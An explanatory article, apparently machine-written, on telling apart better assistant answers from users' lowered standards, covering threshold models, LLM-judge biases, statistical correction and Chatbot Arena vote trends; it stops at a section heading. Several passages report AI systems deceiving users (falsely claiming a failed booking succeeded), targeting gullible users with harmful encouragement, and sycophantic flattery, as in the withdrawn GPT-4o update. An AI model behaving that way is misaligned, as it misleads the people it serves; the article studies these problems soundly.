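# Measuring whether AI assistants make their users easier to satisfy

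## What it means for users to become easier to satisfy

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers written requests using a large language model, which is software that has learned from vast amounts of text to write more of it. The companies behind these assistants measure user satisfaction by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, running surveys, and tracking how many people come back. They usually take a rise in these figures as a sign that the answers have improved, and often they have. But satisfaction depends on the user as well as the answer, and someone who has used an assistant daily for months may accept answers they would once have rejected.

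*Standard-lowering drift* occurs when a user comes to accept answers of a quality they would earlier have rejected. An example is a translator who rewrote every stiff sentence the assistant produced in January but lets stiff sentences through by June. It isn't drift if the translator lets more sentences through because the assistant's writing is no longer stiff. The company's record of approvals looks the same in both cases.

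The definition specifies the "same user" because average satisfaction can rise without anyone becoming easier to satisfy. This happens if demanding customers cancel and easygoing ones stay. Researchers call such losses *attrition*. A shift in the *task mix*, the shares of different kinds of request, can have the same effect. People who give up on asking for legal analysis and ask for birthday poems instead will probably be happier with what they get.

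### A threshold model

A small model helps to keep these things apart. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses one for votes on pairs of answers, where a voter rejects both if even the better one isn't good enough. In the version for a single answer, the user accepts the answer when its perceived quality *q* is higher than the user's *acceptance threshold* *r* (*q* > *r*).

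Perceived quality, *q*, depends on the answer, the task, and the user's *scrutiny*, which is how closely they examine the answer and so how many of its flaws they notice. *Audited quality*, *a*, is what a check independent of the user's reaction would find. Then *q* = *a* + *m*, where *m* is the undeserved credit an answer gets because the user missed some of its flaws. Acceptance can therefore rise because answers got better (higher *a*), because the user's threshold for accepting an answer fell (lower *r*), or because the user scrutinized answers less (higher *m*).

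Suppose perceived quality *q* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the user accepts answers whose perceived quality is above a threshold *r*. The share of answers accepted is then Φ(μ − *r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. If μ and *r* are both 0, the user accepts half of all answers. Raising μ to 0.5 increases the share to Φ(0.5), about 69%, and lowering *r* to −0.5 instead has the same effect. Because the share depends only on the difference between μ and *r*, no amount of satisfaction data can distinguish a rise in perceived quality from a drop in the threshold.

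| Case | Mean audited quality | Credit for missed flaws | Threshold | Share accepted | Mean audited quality of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Better answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 69% | 1.01 |
| Lower threshold | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 69% | 0.51 |
| Less scrutiny | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 0.51 |

The last column shows what an audit would add. Accepted answers are better than before if the assistant's answers have improved, and worse if users have become easier to satisfy, because users now accept answers they would once have rejected. An auditor who grades a sample of accepted answers at two dates can therefore tell which change occurred, at least in this simplified case where only one thing changes at a time.

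An audit of accepted answers can't distinguish a lower threshold from less scrutiny, and neither can a vote, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. They suggest using answers with known flaws. A test could give users an answer with a planted error, let them accept or reject it, and only then ask what was wrong with it. Among users who accepted the answer, those who can name the error have a threshold low enough to tolerate it, while those who can't name it didn't see it. The question about the error has to come last because asking people to look for mistakes makes them look harder. People who take the test repeatedly will also start to expect planted errors.

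A user with a lower threshold knows what they are accepting, but one who scrutinizes less may accept answers they would still reject if they saw the flaws. A warning or a highlighted source could change that user's mind. The table also makes low scrutiny look slightly better than it is, because it adds the same half point to every answer, whereas real readers miss flaws haphazardly. When a user's threshold drops to −0.5, the extra answers they accept are ones that had fallen just short, while an inattentive user may accept some that are far worse.

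### Where the worry comes from

Earlier work on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a person sees next, also considered whether software might make its users easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that a recommender rewarded for long-run engagement can increase it either by serving people's tastes or by moving people toward tastes that are easier to serve. They simulated users whose preferences shift with what they see, and compared a recommender that pursued immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a reward, to maximize engagement over the whole sequence. The long-horizon recommender scored higher when judged by users' preferences at each moment (7.49 against 5.71), but lower when judged by the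 preferences the same users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99). The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would show. Users' choices became more predictable in some regions of taste, so steering them there increased engagement.

An assistant that learns from approval faces a similar incentive, since a thumbs-up counts the same whether it comes from a good answer or an undemanding user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. The model learned to report success when a booking failed out of the user's sight. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful wishes in users who would reward that and to behave properly with everyone else, even when the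 easily swayed users made up only 2% of the total. The model identified users who were already gullible rather than making them so. Williams and colleagues also note that current training methods maximize short-term outcomes, which would give a model little direct reward for lowering a user's standards over months. The simulations don't rule out such a drift in standards as a side effect, but they are not evidence that it has happened to anyone.

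### Why standards might rise instead

Older work in psychology and marketing suggests roughly the opposite. The psychologist Harry Helson held that people judge a stimulus against an *adaptation level*, a reference point that combines their past experiences. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* describes it as a geometric mean of past stimuli, weighted according to how recent they are. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, on satisfaction with payments, gives a simpler version: *J* = *k*(*S* − *S̄*), where the judgment *J* depends on how far a stimulus *S* is above or below the average *S̄* of past ones, and *k* sets the scale.

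*bayes4psy* (Demšar, Repovš and Štrumbelj, 2020), a paper on statistical software, includes a demonstration of this with film canisters. Participants held canisters they could not see and rated their weight on a verbal scale from "very very light" to "very very heavy". One group spent ten rounds on canisters of 45 to 85 grams and the other on canisters of 145 to 185 grams. Both groups then switched, without being told, to the same set of 95 to 135 grams. The group that had started with the light canisters judged these heavier, with an estimated rating at the switch of 7.69 to 8.39, against 5.20 to 6.43 for the other group. The two groups' ratings converged over the following rounds.

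When the threshold model is applied to quality instead of weight, the threshold *r* can change. If a user accepts an answer whenever it beats their average past experience by some fixed margin, *r* moves one for one with that average. Better answers raise acceptance from 50% to 69% at first, but once the user is used to them, *r* has also risen to 0.5 and acceptance is back at 50%. Psychologists call this general pattern the hedonic treadmill. It fits what Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where voters grew harsher toward models that had not changed.

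In Helson's account, standards follow experience, so they can fall as well as rise. A user whose provider switches to a cheaper model without telling them should come to expect less, and so perhaps should someone who used to read careful human prose all day and now reads mostly the assistant's. *Exposure*, meaning how much a person has used an assistant and of what quality, therefore matters for any study of drift, because six months of use could raise or lower the threshold. Timing also matters, because the effect of the earlier canister weights faded as participants handled new ones. A shift in standards measured on one afternoon may be gone a few weeks later.

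In Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory, from *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), satisfaction depends on what a person expected and on *disconfirmation*, the gap between the expectation and what they got. Oliver tested this in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot. If the answer stays the same but the expectation rises, the gap shrinks or turns negative, which is again the rising-standards story. But in later accounts of the theory, expectations also affect how people perceive performance, so a user who expects a good answer may judge a mediocre one generously. Both *r* and *q* would then rise, and only data could show which rises more.

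Marketing research has a concept close to the acceptance threshold. *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman, 1993) distinguishes *desired service*, the level a customer hopes for, from *adequate service*, the level the customer will accept. The range between them is called the zone of tolerance. Based on sixteen focus groups with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and a truck-leasing business, the paper concludes that the desired level rises gradually with experience, while the adequate level moves readily in both directions. The adequate level rises when customers have better alternatives or expect good service, and falls when they lack alternatives. As one insurance customer put it, "Sometimes you just don't have many options". Customers also demand less when they feel they haven't done their own part properly, which seems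 similar to a user blaming a poor answer on a poorly written prompt.

Zeithaml and colleagues drew these propositions from conversations about hotels and car repair, and offered them as hypotheses to test. They are still useful here because they show how a threshold could fall while people go on wanting the same things. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. By 2025, daily use in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This doesn't settle whether they had come to tolerate worse service, because the descriptions are closer to desired service than to adequate service. Showing people their own words and asking if they still agree also makes agreement easy.

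### When asking less of an assistant is reasonable

Drift, as defined above, can benefit the user. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and reliably catches any error, and that an uncaught error takes thirty minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than one answer in fifteen is wrong. A user who checked everything when one answer in ten was wrong, and who stops when the rate falls to one in fifty, will accept a few bad answers they would earlier have caught, but will spend less time overall than if they had kept checking. People likewise check a dependable colleague's work or a good reference book less often.

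This makes harm hard to demonstrate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) argues that following AI advice is usually rational, so a study that finds people following it may have found an efficient division of labor. The study therefore examined the criterion people use to decide whether to answer at all. It found that advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward, which is harder to defend as sensible delegation. The shift resembles a lower threshold for being satisfied, but the experiment measured people's readiness to give an answer of their own, not their standard for an assistant's work over months.

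Users can keep trusting an assistant after their reasons for trusting it no longer hold, because once they stop checking its output, they stop seeing evidence that they should start again. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made study materials in a university course, describes how this could happen. Students relied on a label saying that an expert had checked the material, and their trust was in a tutor they knew. This was reasonable while the tutor really checked. But the label could stay on the page after the volume of material outgrew the time for checking, or after a model update changed the output. The study raises this as a risk but did not observe it happening. It recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when.

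There is better evidence that low scrutiny can do harm in a single session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Accurate advice improved results, while faulty advice pushed accuracy below that of people working without AI. Consulting the assistant raised confidence even when it led people to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment. Because the experimenters set the quality of the advice, the drop in accuracy can be attributed to the faulty advice. The experiments were not designed to show whether people surrender more after a year of use than after a day.

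*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking AI answers against a source document. Explanations written by a language model sped up checking without lowering overall accuracy, but they also increased reliance on the AI and trust in it. One interpretation is that people who accept more answers infer that the system must be accurate, trust it more, and then examine the next answers less critically. This loop would lower users' standards over time even if the assistant didn't change, so it could link effects within a single session to long-run ones. It is still a conjecture, offered to explain differences between conditions in one experiment.

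To show a loss, a researcher needs evidence that the audited quality of accepted answers fell and that the damage (a wrong figure in a filed report, a bug in released code) outweighs the time saved. A fall in *r* or in scrutiny is not enough on its own. Showing users the flaws they let pass and asking whether they would still accept the answer would help separate those who had stopped looking, who will often say no, from those whose threshold had dropped, who will still accept it. Researchers can also test whether scrutiny recovers when the stakes rise or the assistant gets worse. A sensible user looks harder in both cases, so if scrutiny stays low through both, habit is a better explanation than a deliberate weighing of risk against time.

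Even with such evidence, the user's earlier standard isn't necessarily the better one. Carroll and colleagues call it a very crude choice to treat initial preferences as the safe baseline, because people change their minds for good reasons and a system shouldn't work to keep their preferences fixed. A new user may insist on a formal tone, or on sources for trivial facts, and later find that neither was worth the bother.

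### What each kind of study holds fixed

Detecting drift means watching the user's threshold or scrutiny while something else stays put, and the available designs differ in what that something is.

| Study design | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality audit, by experts or by an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another's answers) | The yardstick for quality | Users and their tasks |
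| Repeated verdicts on a *frozen model* (a version that does not change after release) | The model | The questions people ask, and who votes |
| Repeated ratings of a *fixed reference answer* (a saved question and answer) | The question and the answer | The user's memory of the earlier rating |
| Panel | The people, as long as they stay | The assistant and the task mix |
| Chat logs | Nothing by design; analysts can match users or tasks afterwards | The assistant, the tasks and the users |
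| Randomized trial | The average make-up of the groups at the start | Use outside the trial, and who drops out |
| Ban, outage or staggered rollout | The cause of the change in access, which lies outside the user's control | Other events at the same time |

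## Checking answer quality independently of users

Comparing satisfaction with quality requires a measure of quality that isn't biased by the same things that bias users. Suppose an assistant adopts a confident style that hides its mistakes, so users give every answer half a point of undeserved credit, as in the threshold model's case of less scrutiny. If the style misleads the auditor too, every grade will be half a point too high, and the accepted answers will appear to average 1.01 instead of 0.51. The figures would be exactly the same if the assistant had really improved by half a point.

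Experts are slow and expensive, so LLM judges now do much of this grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If 70% of an assistant's answers are correct, this judge passes 72% of them (0.9 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). If the share of correct answers drops to 60%, the judge passes 66%, so a ten-point decline looks like a six-point one. If the wrong answers also become more persuasive and the judge passes 45% of them, its pass rate is 72% again and doesn't show the decline at all.

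### What LLM judges reward

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers, so a model used to judge answers can pick up people's biases as well as their good judgment, and it may have biases from other sources too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for bias by rewriting answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Judges like these could rate a more flattering assistant as better even if its users had no preference.

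The effect of length on AI judges' verdicts has changed in the past two years. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges two answers, one known to be better, and then altered something that shouldn't affect the verdict. They counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge from 2024, favored padded answers. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding. Adding it to the better answer changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts. The order of the answers also had little effect on the newer judges' verdicts, but an emotional tone or an invented citation affected them as much as it had affected the older judges' verdicts. Marking down an answer for a fake citation may be reasonable, so that result is less clearly a bias.

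A judge that prefers longer answers may be biased toward length, or it may only be recognizing thoroughness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested these explanations separately by padding some answers without adding content and cutting others short so that they were incomplete. Three of its judges preferred the padded versions, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 where zero means indifference, but they also picked the complete answer over the truncated one 88–100% of the time. A Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded versions (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. Because results differ so much between judges, an auditor should run this check on any judge they use, which can be done in an afternoon.

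LLM judges also reward confidence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), they gave confident interview answers an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, whether or not the answers were correct. The size of the effect depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more assertive moved the probability of a verdict in the expected direction by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt, but by at most 2 under the most resistant one. An assistant that stopped saying "I'm not sure" could therefore score higher with many judges without becoming more accurate, and hurried users might well make the same mistake.

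The evidence on agreement is more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how much answers validated a user's claim and whether the claim deserved it, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this was harmless because it reflected agreement with correct claims, but on invalid moral or interpersonal claims the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the gap was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 on the invalid moral claims. A judge tuned on the Arena votes could therefore learn to favor agreement with users who are wrong, though one tuned on Community Alignment probably wouldn't.

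Grading instructions can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". A small model trained to score well under such rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test questions, against 36.93% when the rubrics favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked twenty values likely to increase sycophancy, and rubrics for randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, an auditor checking whether answers are correct shouldn't have a judge grade them for supportiveness.

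Using a judge that was never trained on human preferences probably won't remove the bias toward agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference training makes sycophancy worse when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that earn the highest reward, which is compatible with the tendency existing before that training. Yang and colleagues measured how models answer, so applying their results to judges is an inference. It suggests testing a judge directly for a bias toward agreement, however its developers trained it.

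### When approval and quality come apart

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, analyzes a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model classified each interaction by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, endorsing a questionable belief without challenge has moderate potential to distort beliefs, and confirming a delusion has severe potential. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

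This is good evidence that users often approve of exchanges that could mislead them, but it has several limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked everything except the flagged answer. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Anthropic notes that people who rate conversations may not be typical, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably overrepresented. The flags measure potential for distortion rather than quality, so someone who asks for a breakup message and gets a well-written one may fall into the flagged group. The classifier was also an LLM judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

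When a conversation contained signs that the user had already followed the assistant's value judgment or sent a message it had drafted, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below baseline. This is partly built in, because the signs included expressions of regret. But people can't mark an answer down for an error they don't know about, and users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above baseline.

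Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to score answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. A preference model like this wouldn't reward the behavior, as raw thumbs-up counts might, but it would mostly fail to detect it if used to check answers.

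A more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training reward. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

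OpenAI's checks mostly missed this. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

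This is the developer's own account, and it gives no figures. The update was also live too briefly to show whether any user's standards fell. But user approval and automated tests both gave favorable results despite the problem, so agreement between two measures is weak evidence of quality if the same bad answers can score well on both.

### Ways to audit answers

Expert grading is the most direct way to check answer quality without relying on users. Language models can also grade answers, but they were too generous in two studies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written test for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both the official examining committee and GPT-4o marked the papers. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it scored every paper higher than the committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses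 the committee found. It gave 90 points to the best paper and 85 to a much worse one. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. A newer model, GPT-5.4, gave the assistant's answers an average of 1.442 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.240 from human raters.

Experts also disagree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had pairs of experts check answers to 101 professional tasks against lists of specific criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.589, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about equally well, at 0.605. Judges may do better checking narrow criteria than grading a whole essay. In either case, two experts should grade at least some of the same answers, so the audit can report how much they disagree.

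Taste matters much less where an answer can be checked against a key or by running code. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge the official answers to legal questions, and the judge agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. Its errors were usually too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The judge in the Polish exam was too lenient instead. It also had a model solution, but had to compare a long argument with it. But much of what people ask of assistants, such as personal advice or a tactful email, has no answer key, and an assistant could improve at arithmetic while its advice got worse.

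Auditors can also test their judge by planting known mistakes in some answers and counting how many it catches. This shows how often it would miss real mistakes of that kind. Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better of two answers and checked whether the judge changed its verdict, as it should. A drift study would need planted mistakes in both old and new answers, because a judge may overlook a mistake in fluent recent prose that it would catch in a clumsier older answer. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than those an assistant makes on its own.

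Later outcomes depend least on anyone's taste. A researcher can check whether code needed repair, the tax office rejected a form, or a user regretted sending a message. But these outcomes take time to appear and have other causes too, and researchers never learn about many of them. This last problem is worst for Anthropic's users with false beliefs, because the harm continued and they didn't complain.

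Whatever the method, a comparison over time should regrade old and new answers together with one fixed judge, because grades from different judges aren't comparable. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), two judges labeled 6.67% and 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic, apparently because they treated noncommittal answers differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of one small judge's verdicts but only about 12–15% of stronger judges' verdicts. A company that upgrades its judge every few months can easily mistake the upgrade for a change in its assistant. For example, if it had replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 2026 model, a long-winded assistant would have seemed to get worse.

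The judge's prompt has to stay fixed too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and varied only the worked examples shown to the judge. When most of the examples showed an answer being accepted, measured accuracy rose by as much as 26.8 points. The safest procedure is to save a random sample of answers from both periods with their full conversations, remove dates and version names, shuffle them, and grade them all in one run. The judge also needs the facts as they stood when each answer was written, or it may mark an old answer wrong because the facts have since changed.

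Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for this effect. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach 89.6% accuracy by majority vote if their errors were independent, but only 81.6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

### Correcting a judge with expert grades

A fixed judge can still make different mistakes on old and new answers. The remedy is to have experts grade a random sample from each period, measure how far the judge is off, and subtract. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. For a judge that passes or fails answers, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

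θ̂ = p̂ − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ* − *Y*),

where p̂ is the judge's pass rate on a large sample, *m* is the number of answers the experts grade, and *Ŷ* and *Y* are the judge's and the expert's verdicts on each of those, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of answers in both periods, and experts grade 400 answers from each. They find that the judge overstates the pass rate by 12 points in the first period and by 18 in the second.

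| | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Judge's overstatement | 12 points | 18 points | +6 |
| Corrected pass rate | 68% | 62% | −6 |
| Standard error | 2.25 points | 2.25 points | 3.2 |

The raw scores did not change, but the corrected scores fell by six points, which suggests that quality declined. If users' approval held steady over the same period, they were accepting worse answers, although the tasks or the users may also have changed.

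The six-point fall isn't established yet. Suppose the difference between judge and expert has a standard deviation of 0.45, which corresponds to disagreement on a little over a fifth of the answers. The standard error is 0.45/√400, or 2.25 points, in each period, and √2 times that, about 3.2 points, for the change. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.2 points to a rise of 0.2, which just includes zero. This ignores sampling error in the judge's own pass rate, which is negligible if the judge grades ten thousand answers per period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point fall, the experts would need to grade about 880 answers in each period.

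The judge adds little precision in this example. The experts' 800 grades alone would give a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 when the judge is included. A judge that agreed with experts more often would save more of the experts' time. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's scores between 0 and 1 according to how useful they are. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that, in large samples, this never does worse than the human grades alone. In its simulations of cases with no real difference, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept to their stated error rate. The correction can perform badly with very few human grades, so the paper's software reports no judge statistics when there are fewer than 15.

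The judge's error needs to be measured separately in each period, even though measuring it once would be cheaper. In the example, using one measurement for both periods would mean subtracting 12 points each time and wrongly finding no change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can give an even worse result when comparing two models. On biology questions with known answers, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction based on a shared set of human grades widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, because the judges were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. Correcting each model with its own graded sample put the more accurate model ahead by 14.9 and 13.7 points, which overstated its lead. The same reasoning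 applies to an assistant before and after an update.

Fiedler recommends reporting how often the judge is right on good answers and on bad ones, separately for each model, and making weaker claims when those rates are low or differ between models. An audit of drift should do the same for each period. The answers that experts grade also have to be chosen at random within each period, because grading only the answers users complained about would measure the judge's accuracy only on those answers.

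Experts probably use AI assistants too, so their own standards may drift. If they grade the first 400 answers in January and the next 400 in June, a six-point change in scores might come from a shift in their standards rather than in the assistant's answers. They should grade both batches together without knowing which is which, or at least see the same reference answers in each session.

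## Verdicts on unchanged models at Chatbot Arena

If people's verdicts on a model change while the model stays the same, the cause must be the people, what they ask, or how the website delivers the answers. Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They found that voters became harder to satisfy, the opposite of a drift toward lower standards.

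### Absolute and relative verdicts

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, and two anonymous models, A and B, answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the names can't influence it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to score answers on the same scale. They included "tie" and "both are bad" for voters who were unsure.

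A vote for A is a *relative* verdict. The voter liked A more than B, but both answers may have been excellent or terrible. A vote of "both are bad" is an *absolute* verdict, because even the better answer fell below the voter's acceptance threshold:

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the perceived quality of the two answers. Something outside the voter, such as harder requests, can also make these rejections more common.

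Chen and colleagues kept only votes between two models they counted as frozen. These were 33 dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights, such as Llama 2 70B. They excluded 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that a provider could switch to a newer version. That left 2,231 pairs of models.

Arena's overall rejection rate can't show whether voters changed, because weak models left the site and stronger ones joined. The analysis therefore compares each pair of models only with itself, using a regression of the form

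rejection = α + β × (months since May 2023) + error,

with a separate baseline α for each pair. The baseline absorbs how good the two models are, so β measures how fast rejections of the same pair rise or fall.

### Harsher verdicts, same ranking

The rejection rate for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18); the average rate was 17.1%. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the rate rose by 1.91 points a month. Half the votes were on pairs that met over about two months or less, so the long-run trend comes from many short, overlapping runs. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rate rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

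Fourteen pairs of models received at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Their rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. They included pairs of leading 2023 models, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, as well as pairs with small open models. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, an estimate that doesn't require a regression.

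The threshold model gives an estimate of the size of this change, assuming that the two models in a pair are equally good and that perceived quality follows a normal distribution. If the quality of their two answers varies independently, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% corresponds to a threshold 0.23 standard deviations higher. If the two answers are always good or bad together, because some requests are hard for every model, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations higher. In both cases, the share of answers that a voter would accept when judging them one at a time falls by about 8 or 9 percentage points.

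The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while ties stayed about as common as before. When voters picked an answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's about as often throughout the period. It won 66.5% of these decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over those seven months, rejections rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share moved by at most 1.9 points either way, at 95% confidence. But in 2023, its share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and only partly recovered.

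The stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, which counts against some other explanations. If voters had started clicking at random, the share would have moved toward 50%. If requests had become much harder, it would probably have risen, because strong models beat weaker ones more often on hard tasks. In a test by Chiang and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of game-programming requests but only 53% of requests about movies. Two such effects could have canceled each other out, but only if they did so month after month.

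The rejection rate across the site rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. The overall rejection rate alone therefore shows neither the improvement in the models nor the rise in voters' standards.

### The same voters and new arrivals

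Average verdicts could have become harsher because tolerant early enthusiasts left and more critical people replaced them. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing each voter's earlier and later verdicts. Among the 24,508 people who voted over a span of at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a smaller group who judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, rejections of that pair rose by 2.30 points a month. This second estimate is less precise because it is based on only 11,642 votes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6.

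Each "voter" is a scrambled network address. An office or a family may share one, and someone who votes from home and from a phone may have two. New people voting from an old address could therefore look like one person whose standards had risen. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because newcomers' verdicts became harsher more slowly than verdicts from returning addresses.

Chen and colleagues measured newcomers separately, using only the first recorded vote from each address. People were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so any higher standard must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from using better assistants. Later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, which comparing first votes can't rule out.

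Voting itself may make people a little harsher. Within the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted fewer times. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduced the rise in the same voters' rejection rate from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

A single impressive answer doesn't seem to make voters harsher. Arena chooses which models a person sees, so Chen and colleagues could check whether voters judged more harshly right after seeing a strong model. They didn't, and when the researchers compared each voter's own votes, voters were very slightly more lenient after a strong model. This fits adaptation-level theory, which holds that people's standards follow their accumulated experience. But the average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, so the data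 can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that grew steadily, such as public complaints about AI.

### Other explanations for the rise

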